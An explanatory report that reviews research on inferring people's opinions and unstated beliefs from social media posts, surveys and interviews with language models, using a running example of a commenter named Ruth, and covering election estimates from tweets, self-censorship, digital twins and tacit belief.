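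This doesn't help if graduates who tweet vote differently from graduates who don't, so the researchers added a second correction based on national polling averages. Suppose 70% of the users support Biden but polls put his national support at 50%. His supporters are then 1.4 times as common in the sample as in the country, and everyone else is 0.6 times as common, so his supporters are over-represented relative to everyone else by a factor of 1.4/0.6, or 2.33. A group that supports him by 4 to 1 (80%) in the sample gets corrected odds of 4/2.33, or 1.7 to 1 (63%). The method therefore depends on ordinary polls for the national level of support and uses the tweets mainly to estimate differences between states and groups.

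The table shows the typical error in the gap between the two main parties, in percentage points. The error is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Method | Typical error by state |
|---|---|
| National election survey, with the same statistical model | 3 |
| Each state's 2016 result plus the true national swing | 3 |
| Forecast by FiveThirtyEight, a polling website | 5 |
| GPT-3.5, ten tweets per person | 6 |
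| GPT-3.5, five tweets per person | 10 |
| Paid human readers, ten tweets per person | 11 |

An error of 6 points is close to FiveThirtyEight's, and labelling cost about one cent per person. But the second row shows how much of the pattern was already in the 2016 results, which Cerina and Duch also gave to their statistical model. That row isn't a real forecast, because nobody knows the true national swing before an election. A fairer test is how well a method explains which states moved more than others. The GPT-3.5 version explained 22% of that variation for the Democrats and just over 40% for the Republicans, compared with roughly 60% for FiveThirtyEight. The tweets probably added information, though less than good polling.

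These results are weak evidence of whether each person's label was right, because nobody asked the users. The researchers could only compare GPT-3.5's labels with those of paid human readers. The model and the readers gave the same 2020 choice to 81% of the 3,537 users compared. When both picked a major party, they agreed 97% of the time. But although the readers labeled 354 users as non-voters and the model labeled a similar number, 366, only 71 users were in both groups.

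Cerina and Duch also estimate that replacing the human readers with GPT-3.5 would move an extra 590 of every 1,000 users into the highest income bracket, over $100,000. An estimate based on the labels can still be accurate despite such errors if income adds little information once past votes are known, but an advertiser who used the labels to find rich people would waste a lot of money.

GPT-3.5's training data also included the result of the 2020 election. Cerina and Duch think it unlikely that the model used this to adjust thousands of separate judgements, but they can't rule it out. To avoid this problem, *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used a similar method during the 2024 campaign with a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023.

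PoSSUM, the system described there, searched X (formerly Twitter) for tweets about the candidates and about trending topics. It discarded accounts that seemed to belong to organisations or people outside the US, and filled quotas for sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote using the model's guesses. It collected twice as many tweets from people found through trending topics, because their posts might never mention politics.

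PoSSUM's final poll used about 1,050 people and picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), but most states aren't close, and copying the 2020 winners would have got 45 right. Its estimates of the gap between the parties were typically off by 7.3 points overall and by about 3 points in the seven closest states, which they put in the wrong order. Only 61% of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Even so, PoSSUM's average error was similar to that of the average pollster in the states where both had polled.

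PoSSUM's estimates matched conventional polls for some subgroups but not others. The polls showed Hispanic voters moving 18.9 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while PoSSUM estimated a shift of only 1.1. For Black voters, PoSSUM estimated 8.7 points against the polls' 8.4, a much closer match than the polling company YouGov achieved. Cerina suspects that the model labelled some conservative Hispanic users as white because it assumed that members of minorities don't support Republicans, which would have left those users out of the Hispanic estimate.

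Group estimates therefore work best when researchers can correct them using census figures, past results or polls. A council that wants to know what the town thinks of Ruth's bus lane will usually have no such data, and would have to trust the comments.

### People who post little or nothing

Of the 15,160 people who gave Joseph and colleagues a valid Twitter handle, 48% had never sent a tweet. Only 22% had tweeted about Trump, 18% about lockdowns, 12% about masks and 9% about vaccines, in a year when all four were constantly in the news. Those who tweeted about Trump did so 146 times on average.

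The Pew Research Center likewise reported in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults. A random sample of tweets will therefore come mostly from that quarter. Sampling accounts instead, as Cerina and Duch did, keeps the busiest people from dominating but still excludes anyone with no posts.

People stay silent for many reasons. Most people who don't tweet about vaccines are probably just not interested in tweeting about them, and their silence is very weak evidence of what they think. People who have a view and want to express it but decide not to are a harder problem.

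Surveys suggest that self-censorship is common. The political scientists James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland found that the share of Americans who felt less free to speak their minds than they used to rose from 13% in 1954 to 40% in 2019. That question covers all speech, and someone can feel less free than before and still say nearly everything. In a more specific 2020 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 62% agreed that the political climate stopped them from saying things they believed because others might find them offensive, including 77% of conservatives and 52% of liberals.

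If conservatives hold back more than liberals, that would help explain why tweets looked more liberal than survey answers in Joseph and colleagues' data. But holding back mainly changes who appears in the data, and doesn't by itself make anyone post the opposite of what they think.

In the 1970s, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in the minority go quiet, which makes their side look smaller and leads more of them to go quiet. Cerina and Duch considered this explanation when two of their samples showed Republican support falling late in the 2020 campaign. They rejected it because the fall appeared when paid readers labelled people, but not when GPT-3.5 read ten tweets from each of nearly the same people. The decline was probably a labelling error.

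Some people disguise what they post. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes Indonesians who wrote "G4Z4" for Gaza or posted pictures of watermelons to get past platforms' filters. The paper also reports that interviewees would feel less free to use social media if AI could guess their politics from it, so profiling may itself make people say less.

### Saying what one doesn't think

People sometimes go further and express a view they don't hold. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, meaning misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In Kuran's account, people weigh the satisfaction of being honest against the rewards and punishments they expect from others, which depend on how many others have already spoken out.

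Suppose ten employees all privately dislike their company's new policy, and each will criticise it on the staff forum once enough colleagues have done so. The first will post before anyone else does, the second needs one other critic, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first person's post is enough for the second, and eventually all ten post. If the second person needed two other critics instead of one, only the first would post, and profiles based on the forum would miss the other nine people's dislike of the policy.

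Opinions about the policy are the same in both cases, and only one person's caution differs. But a reader of the forum would count ten critics in one case and one in the other. If the other nine write polite messages of support to be safe, the count is nine to one in favour. Kuran used this kind of model to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

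For someone inferring beliefs, falsification is worse than silence. If a person writes nothing on a topic, a careful model can mark the belief as unknown. But if they argue clearly and confidently for a view they don't hold, the better a model interprets the text, the higher the probability it will assign to the wrong answer. Methods that favour the most confident judgements don't protect against this.

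Kuran's theory doesn't establish how often people misstate their views in ordinary comment sections, and this is hard to measure because people who do it have a reason to hide it. The pressure should be strongest where people post under their real names and their audience includes an employer or a government. Ruth has little reason to lie about a bus lane, though she might if her brother were a bus driver who read her comments.

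### Sharing without believing

A shared article is weaker evidence of belief than a written comment. For the 2021 paper *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed about 1,000 Americans headlines from social media, half of them true and half false. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it.

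People were fairly good at telling true headlines from false ones when the researchers asked about accuracy. When considering what to share, they were influenced much less by whether a headline was true and more by whether it suited their politics. They rated 18% of the false headlines that favoured their own side as accurate, but would have considered sharing 37% of them.

Different people answered the two questions, so the experiment doesn't show directly that any one person would share a headline while disbelieving it. But random assignment should make the groups similar, and a gap that large means many of the people willing to share a headline would not have rated it as accurate. Pennycook and colleagues argue that most of them were thinking about things other than accuracy, such as whether friends would enjoy the story, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. In further experiments, first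 asking people to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline made them more selective about what they shared.

If Ruth shares an article claiming that the bus lane has doubled local pollution, this is some evidence that she dislikes the lane but poor evidence that she believes the claim. Recording "believes pollution has doubled" in her profile confuses disliking the lane with believing the claim.

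Joseph and colleagues' annotators had a similar problem with retweets, which weren't always marked as such. They had to judge the person who retweeted each one, and some of those people were just helping friends sell homemade masks. Language models may also struggle to distinguish sharing a claim from believing it. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* tested whether models given survey participants' profiles could reproduce their belief in misinformation and their willingness to share it. The models gave too much weight to people's attitudes and too little to their social networks.

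### Surveys are not simply the truth

Joseph and colleagues warn against assuming that the survey is right whenever it disagrees with the posts. They treat the two as complementary and call neither the best measure.

People also tend to give socially approved answers in surveys, such as telling interviewers that they vote and follow health advice more than they really do. Some respondents to the COVID survey who said they followed mask guidelines closely probably didn't. If someone gave that answer but complained about masks on Twitter, they might have been more honest in the tweet.

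Surveys don't reach everyone equally either. Before any statistical correction, the high-quality national election survey that Cerina and Duch used for comparison understated the Republicans' position relative to the Democrats by 8 or 9 points, averaged across states. That error is larger than the 5 points that remained in their Twitter estimates after correction.

Surveys can also miss the setting in which people form and express opinions. *MindVote* tested 15 language models on 3,918 polls that users had posted on Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese social network. Models trained further on conventional surveys predicted the results less accurately than general-purpose models did, which suggests that training on surveys transfers poorly to polls on social media.

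The better record depends on what one wants to predict. Ruth's comments are probably the better guide to what she will say at a public meeting, since the audience and the social pressure are similar. For predicting her vote in a secret ballot, an anonymous survey is a closer match.

Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce the pressure to give an approved answer. They show half of the respondents three harmless items and ask how many they support, without asking which. The other half see the same three items plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.2 and the second's is 2.0, about 80% support the sensitive item, and no respondent has revealed a view on it. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. Most, but not all, of his reported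 popularity seemed to be real. But a list experiment gives only a total, so the researchers couldn't tell which respondents were hiding their opinion.

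## Predicting opinions a person has not stated

If a person has never written about nuclear power, researchers can't check a prediction of that person's view against their writing. They therefore hide some opinions that people did state, give a model the rest, and count how often it predicts the hidden ones correctly. Then they compare that score with a baseline, such as the same model's score without any information about the person.

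This makes it easy to test thousands of guesses, but a hidden opinion isn't quite the same as an unstated one. Everyone in these tests expressed a view on the hidden subject at some point, because they cared about it or were asked in a survey. Ruth may have no view on nuclear power, so a good score on hidden opinions doesn't show that she holds the predicted belief.

### Guessing people's later votes from their earlier ones

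Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, used votes from Debate.org, where users can say which side of a debate they support. They turned each vote into a statement such as "I agree with the following: Euthanasia should be legal." For each of 5,775 users with at least five statements, they sorted the statements by date, showed the models the oldest 80% (about 16 per person on average), and had them predict the newest 20%. They removed earlier statements that were nearly the same as one the models had to predict, so that a model couldn't copy the answer.

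They tested nine small models that anyone can download, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows macro F1 in percent, and random guessing scores about 50.

| What the model knew about the person | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.5 |

With both demographics and earlier opinions, the average model gained only about seven points over having neither. Adding demographics to the earlier opinions raised the average by just 1.3 points, probably because opinions such as votes against abortion and gay marriage already provide much of the same information.

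Demographics helped most with politics, religion and society, where earlier opinions added little to them. Earlier opinions were more useful for sports, entertainment, cars and travel, where people's tastes depend less on which groups they belong to. On some subjects, adding a second kind of information made the guesses worse. In some comparisons, guesses about music and humour were worse with demographics alone than with no information.

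The word "demographics" is misleading here, because it includes the political and religious ideology that users listed on their profiles. A user who lists himself as an atheist has practically answered the question of whether there is a god. Ruth's age and address would help much less in predicting her answer.

Malone and colleagues also give an example of a model's reasoning about a user, a 23-year-old man who lists himself as agnostic and has disagreed with the statement that humans are "the main focus of God". The model concluded that he was an atheist and would therefore reject the claim that one needs a God to explain the creation of the universe. That guess is reasonable, but the reasoning is flawed because an agnostic hasn't ruled God out. If the hidden statement had been "There is no god", the same reasoning could easily have produced a wrong answer.

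Larger models would probably do better. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 61.5 with both kinds of information, while the 4-billion version scored 56.6. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than either.

### Placing beliefs on a map

Another way to predict unstated opinions is to work out which opinions tend to go together. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, did this with an embedding, a list of numbers that locates each statement in a space. They took a language model that already placed statements with similar meanings near each other and trained it further on 197,306 positions that 40,280 users took on Debate.org.

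Each training example had three statements. The first might be "I agree that abortion is morally justified". The second was another that people who agreed with the first tended to share, and the third came from the opposing side. Training adjusted the statements' positions on a map so that the first was closer to the second than to the third. As a result, beliefs that the same people hold lie close together even when neither implies the other. For instance, disbelief in God ended up on the same side of the map as support for abortion rights.

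To predict a new opinion, the method places a person at the average position of their known beliefs, measures the distance from there to each side of the new debate, and picks the nearer side. The real space has 768 dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose Ruth has two known opinions, at (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average to (3, 2). If "I agree that nuclear power is dangerous" is at (3, 5), it is 3 units from her. If the opposite statement is at (7, 5), it is 5 units from her, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. The method therefore predicts that she thinks nuclear power is dangerous.

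This method was right 59% of the time on debates it hadn't seen in training, with a macro F1 of 0.59. Always choosing the more common side was right 53% of the time. The original language model, without the training on people's positions, got 56.5%, so learning which beliefs go together added only a little to what the model could already predict from the wording of the statements.

The distances are more useful than the average score suggests, because they show which guesses to trust. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues compared the two distances with this formula:

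$$d^* = \frac{d_{\text{far}} - d_{\text{near}}}{d_{\text{near}}}$$

When d* was close to 0, people chose the nearer side about half the time. That share rose roughly linearly with d*, to nearly 100% at about 1.5. Ruth's d* is (5 − 3)/3, or 0.67, so her chance of choosing the nearer side would be about 72%. Since the method was right only 59% of the time overall, most of the hidden debates must have had two sides at nearly the same distance from the person. Someone using this method could leave an opinion blank in the profile unless d* is large.

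The method was more accurate for people with longer voting histories, and it predicted opinions about religion and philosophy better than opinions about sports and games. It was less accurate for people whose beliefs were spread widely across the map, possibly in part because it averages the positions of a person's beliefs. If half of Ruth's opinions lie in one corner and half in another, her average position is between them, where she may have no opinions.

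The researchers also counted the side a debater argued for as that person's belief, which is wrong for anyone who was arguing for practice.

### Guessing from tweets about something else

Loh and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's opinions on a topic from tweets that didn't mention it. This was a more realistic test than predicting from a list of votes, which someone profiling a stranger rarely has. With 50 tweets per person, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.75 for racial equality and 0.68 for masks, compared with 0.85 for Donald Trump and the 0.50 expected from guessing.

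These scores are higher than those for Debate.org, but the task was easier in some ways. A tweet counted as not mentioning Trump if it contained none of a list of keywords and hashtags. One of the examples complains about "the republicans", which is a strong hint about the writer's view of him. Everyone in the sample had also tweeted at least twice about each of the three subjects, in the United States in 2020, so they were probably more political than most people, and their other tweets probably showed it.

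The researchers took each person's true stance from hashtags in the tweets that did mention the subject, so the scores measure how well GPT-4o predicts what people say elsewhere on Twitter.

The result for masks also hides a large imbalance. Calculations from the published scores show that GPT-4o recognised about 95% of supporters but only about 41% of opponents, although the two groups were almost the same size. It seems to have assumed that people supported masks unless their tweets suggested otherwise, so it would have classed an opponent who tweeted mostly about cooking as a supporter.

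### Twins built from interviews

The most widely quoted results come from people who gave researchers far more information than a comment history contains. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, into a prompt and told a language model to answer questions as that person.

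The main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about people's backgrounds, behaviour and attitudes. The participants took it themselves, then took it again two weeks later. In the first version of the paper, the model gave the same answer as the person to 69% of the questions, while people repeated their own answers to 81%. The researchers divided one figure by the other to get what they call normalised accuracy:

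$$\frac{\text{model's match rate}}{\text{person's own consistency}} = \frac{0.69}{0.81} = 0.85$$

The scoring is meant to avoid penalizing a model for failing to match answers that the person wouldn't repeat either. The model got nearly a third of the answers wrong, but people often quote the result as if it were right 85% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people, points out this mistake.

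Park and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026 and renamed it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The new version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each question. When asked the same questions again, people repeated 79.5% of their answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the match rates.

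| What the guess is based on | Same answer as the person | Normalised accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

Normalised accuracy makes weak methods look good, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. The last column shows each method's improvement over that baseline as a share of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency. For the interview, that is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 50%. By this measure, interviews are clearly useful, while demographics add almost nothing.

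Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that a model is perfect. Suppose Ruth would answer "agree" to a question 80% of the time and "disagree" 20% of the time. If she answered twice, her answers would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicted "agree" would be right 80% of the time, and dividing 80% by 68% gives a normalised accuracy of 1.18.

The match rate for interviews was 69.4% in the new version, about the same as the 68.9% in the first, despite the newer model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people's own consistency also changed, but they suggest that the information a model is given about a person matters more than which model is used.

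The 69.4% may overstate how well an interview reveals opinions that the person didn't mention, because some of the correct answers were stated in the interview or weren't opinions. The researchers estimate that participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. In one example, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model infers that this person probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Interviews were most useful for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being, while earlier survey answers were better for attitudes. Each simulated person's opinions were also more consistent with one another than a real person's are.

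The extra information also did not help predict what people would do with money. Participants played five games in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

### New questions for the same people

A language model can also predict a person's answers from a survey instead of an interview. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500*, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They held back the answers to 88 questions, mostly from well-known experiments on decision-making and a study of what people would buy at different prices. Given the remaining answers, the model predicted these with 71.7% accuracy. People who answered the same questions again scored 81.7%,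 so the model's normalised accuracy was about 0.88.

These percentages include partial credit for near misses, so they aren't the share of answers the model matched exactly. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model guesses 6, the guess is one step off out of a possible six and scores 83%. Partial credit also raises the score for picking answers at random to 59.2%, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.72.

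The twins' mistakes were systematic. About 45% of the people supported increasing deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed it. About 45% of the people also refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the twins. A company or campaign that surveyed the twins instead of the people would have badly misjudged both opinions.

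In the hardest test of these twins, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to whether they would share a particular article. They compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 measures.

| What the model knew | Accuracy, with partial credit | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
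| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Only the question | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Once the model had 14 basic facts about a person, including party and political ideology, hundreds of extra answers did not significantly change its accuracy. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 puts a person on the correct side of the median only about 56% of the time.

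Peng and colleagues point out that the extra answers helped the model rank people in the right order, but did not bring its predictions closer to what each person said. This is an improvement for someone choosing whom to contact first, but not for someone who wants to know what a particular person thinks.

Correlations were lower than average for political questions and for those where one answer is more socially acceptable. Both kinds are common among the opinions a profiler would want to know. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation in any setup was 0.23.

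### Why the results differ so much

Park and colleagues' revision directly tests some of Peng and colleagues' criticisms. Given only a person's demographics, the model matched the answers of a generic simulation 75% of the time and the person's own answers only 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. So richer information can bring a model's answers closer to the individual's than to a generic simulation's.

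The disagreement most likely comes from how closely the opinions a model has to predict relate to the information it is given. Both the interviews and the General Social Survey cover work, family, religion and politics. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new subjects, and little in a personality test indicates what someone thinks about hiring algorithms. Predicting Ruth's opinion of nuclear power from her comments about parking is more like the second case.

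Surveys from other countries fit this explanation. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models on a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. The models were given each person's background and their answers from before 2023, then predicted their answers from 2023. In the main test of 500 people, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no information about the person and 50.7% with background facts. The best setup, which used Gemini 3 Flash, matched 53.6%.

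The models did best on questions that most people answer the same way and on people who give common answers, and worst on divisive questions and people with unusual answers. This makes them less helpful for profiling a person, because a guess is least useful when nearly everybody agrees. Jia and colleagues recommend using such personas mainly to estimate how answers are distributed across a population, and advise the most caution when predicting individuals.

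Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results from a German panel. Their best correlation across people was 0.59, which puts a person on the correct side of the median about 70% of the time. But the panel asks about topics such as employment, family, household equipment and time use, and the models could see up to several hundred of a person's other answers. Many of those answers probably constrain each other. Someone who says she is retired, for example, won't report a long commute to work.

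Some of the highest correlations in this field are calculated across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Peng and colleagues note that this is true of Park and colleagues' study, whose revised paper reports that simulations based on interviews reproduced people's Big Five scores with a correlation of 0.83. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.29 that Peters and Matz found using Facebook posts. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a model can get a high correlation across questions by giving everyone a typical profile. Given only demographics, Park and colleagues' model reached 0.73, although its average error was no smaller than if it had predicted the average for everybody.

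Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations within each person and across people on the Twin-2K-500 data. The within-person correlations were medium to large, but most of the across-person correlations were below 0.30. Only the across-person correlations show whether a model can tell one person from another.

Organising the information better seems to help only slightly. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite the survey answers of each of 100 people as a profile of their background, preferences and way of making decisions. This raised accuracy on the held-back questions by about 1.2 percentage points, and most of the gain came from questions about what people would buy.

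### Asked-for answers are not posts

None of the figures for digital twins applies to a profile based on Ruth's comments, because the researchers chose what people talked about, as in the interviews about personality. Ruth herself chose to comment on parking, school budgets and the library.

The amount of text isn't the main obstacle. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That left roughly 1,300 words per person, less than many commenters have written. The model also didn't depend much on how people expressed themselves. It still matched 68.7% of the answers when given only a list of each interview's main points.

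The benefit, then, came mostly from the facts and views that the questions had brought out. A comment history should help to the extent that it contains the same kind of information. One comment in which Ruth mentions that she is a retired nurse who goes to church every week might help predict her other opinions more than a hundred comments about parking.

The studies of Debate.org and Twitter are closer to Ruth's situation because their users chose what to discuss, but Malone and colleagues' models received clear statements of agreement and disagreement. Someone starting from Ruth's comments would first have to infer her stances from the text, and any mistakes would carry over into the predictions. To measure the difference, researchers could give a model the public posts of people who have also taken the General Social Survey and see how much of the gain from the interviews remains.

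### Sounding like Daniel Dennett

Unlike Ruth, a professional philosopher has written at length about what he believes and why. In an early experiment, reported in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 on Daniel Dennett's writings. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Then 425 people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

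According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than chance. A later review, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), describes the experts' advantage as smaller than expected.

The experts could still tell the difference to some extent. If they chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time, they chose each of the model's four answers about 12% of the time on average, so Dennett's answer was about four times as likely to be chosen as any one of the model's. But at least one of the four imitations was often convincing enough to fool someone who knew his work well.

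The experts had to judge who wrote each answer, so their mistakes show that the model could sound like Dennett, but not how often it agreed with him. Dennett argued that people have free will in every sense worth wanting. If the model had written that free will is an illusion, in his style and with his favourite kinds of example, some readers might still have picked that answer as his. A plain "yes, we have free will" would match his view but wouldn't fool anyone.

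A test of how well a model predicts Dennett's views would use questions that he answered only in work left out of the training data. Judges would identify the position taken in his answer and in the model's, without knowing which was which, and check whether the positions matched. The test would also need a baseline, because many philosophers who share Dennett's general outlook would agree with him on most questions, and a model could score well by giving the standard answer for someone of that school. Only the questions on which Dennett departed from the standard answer would show whether the model had learned anything about him in particular.

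The same distinction matters for Ruth. A chatbot with her comment history could probably write posts for and against nuclear power that her neighbours would be equally likely to take for hers.

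## Beliefs that people hold but do not state

In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett remarked that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, and guessed that this had never occurred to anyone in his audience. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) quotes the remark, which has become a standard example of a tacit belief, one that a person holds without having stated or consciously considered it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Dennett's argument, most people believe this and a million similar things without ever having stopped to think about them.

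It doesn't matter that Ruth's comments don't mention zebras. But she may also have tacit beliefs about politics, money or her neighbours, and she would probably leave those out even if she tried to describe herself fully.

### Believing and being ready to believe

People have too many beliefs to store each one separately. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), by Eric Schwitzgebel, gives the example of Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She believes that the fridge contains fewer than 100 bottles of beer, and presumably also fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on without end. Even without this endless series, nine details of such a belief, including the beer's brand, price and location, could each vary in ten ways, which makes a billion beliefs. If Cynthia's mind stored only 1% of them, it would still hold ten million.

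Philosophers who think of a belief as something like a stored sentence usually say that a person stores some beliefs and derives the rest. On one common definition, a person tacitly believes whatever they could swiftly derive from something they have stored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition draws no sharp line, because swiftness is a matter of degree, and cites William Lycan's 1986 chapter "Tacit Belief".

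The definition also counts too much as belief. A whole number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who knows this rule can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But before doing the sum, most people didn't believe this and were only ready to believe it, a distinction that Schwitzgebel credits to Robert Audi. The definition also implies that people with contradictory beliefs tacitly believe everything, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction in a few short steps.

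Suppose Ruth has assumed for thirty years that nuclear power is dangerous. When she last moved house, she ruled out a village near a reactor without giving it much thought. Her neighbour Anna has never considered whether nuclear power is dangerous. When she comes to the question in a survey, she remembers Chernobyl and ticks "dangerous" within three seconds. Ruth ticks the same box. A model that predicted this answer for both women would be right both times, but only Ruth held the belief before the survey.

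The same doubt applies to the tests in which models predicted people's hidden opinions. Telling Ruth from Anna would require evidence from before the survey, such as what surprised them or what they relied on when making plans. A remark like "at least the wind farm isn't a reactor" would help, but Ruth may never have had a reason to make one.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that response times could distinguish stored beliefs from inferred ones. Recalling something should be quicker than working it out, so people should judge "there are eight planets" faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could isolate this difference, because response times also depend on how long people take to process the sentence.

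Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't separate Ruth from Anna in every case. It distinguishes what people have stored from what they infer, and most people would have to infer the claim about zebras. Dennett says they believed it all along, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say people literally believe only what they have stored. The test also can't be used on old comments, because it needs response times and the comments don't include them.

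### Why writers leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation try to give as much information as the others need, and no more. How much they need depends on what they already know. Robert Stalnaker used the term "common ground" for the information that everyone in a conversation takes for granted and expects the others to take for granted. When Ruth complains about the bus lane, she doesn't explain that buses carry passengers or that cars can't use the lane.

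Writing is therefore a distorted record of what people know. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| More often mentioned | Count | Less often mentioned | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's eyes | 18,455,030 | Someone's spleen | 47,216 |
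| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |

Some of these counts are crude. "Was late" includes "it was late", which is about the time of night. But Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, and it found 31,168 instances of "a person may be late" and only 14 of "a person may be on time". Its counts for murder show the opposite pattern, with 16,890 for murdering and 41,215 for breathing, at least partly because it discards claims about murder that don't include a victim.

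Crashes allow a better comparison because there are official figures. The United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The web text mentioned car crashes about 1.7 million times, or 0.4 times per crash, and plane crashes about 604,000 times, or about 7,300 times per crash. These ratios are rough because the text wasn't limited to one country or year, but that can't explain such a large difference.

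Gordon and Van Durme studied general knowledge, not individual authors. A profile of one author doesn't need to include beliefs that everyone shares, such as that people breathe. The unstated beliefs that matter for a profile are those that one group takes for granted and another rejects. For example, members of a church forum have little reason to write that God exists, so a program that counted explicit statements of that belief could find fewer there than in a forum where believers and atheists argue every day.

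Leaving something out can occasionally be informative. Gordon and Van Durme describe research based on the observation that a text calling someone a Canadian citizen usually won't add that the person was born in Canada, but probably would mention it if the person was born in Egypt. The same reasoning could apply to beliefs. Suppose Ruth writes that she is a vegetarian, and 80% of vegetarians think it is wrong to kill animals for food. Suppose also that half of the other vegetarians would have mentioned a different reason, such as their cholesterol, while only a tenth of those with the moral belief would have stated it. If Ruth gives no reason, the chance that she has the moral belief rises from 80% to

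$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.72}{0.82} \approx 0.88$$

In practice, nobody knows these percentages. They would also change with the setting, since people explain their diet more often on a cooking forum than in comments on an article about parking.

### Recovering unstated beliefs from one comment

Suppose Ruth writes: "The council is closing the library on Sundays again. Not one of them has children at school." A reader could try to infer her unstated beliefs from what her sentences presuppose, from the gap in her argument, and from what people with similar opinions tend to believe.

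Someone who writes "The council is closing the library on Sundays again" takes it for granted that the library has closed on Sundays before. Linguists call this a presupposition. One way to recognise it is to negate the sentence. "The council isn't closing the library on Sundays again" still implies an earlier closure.

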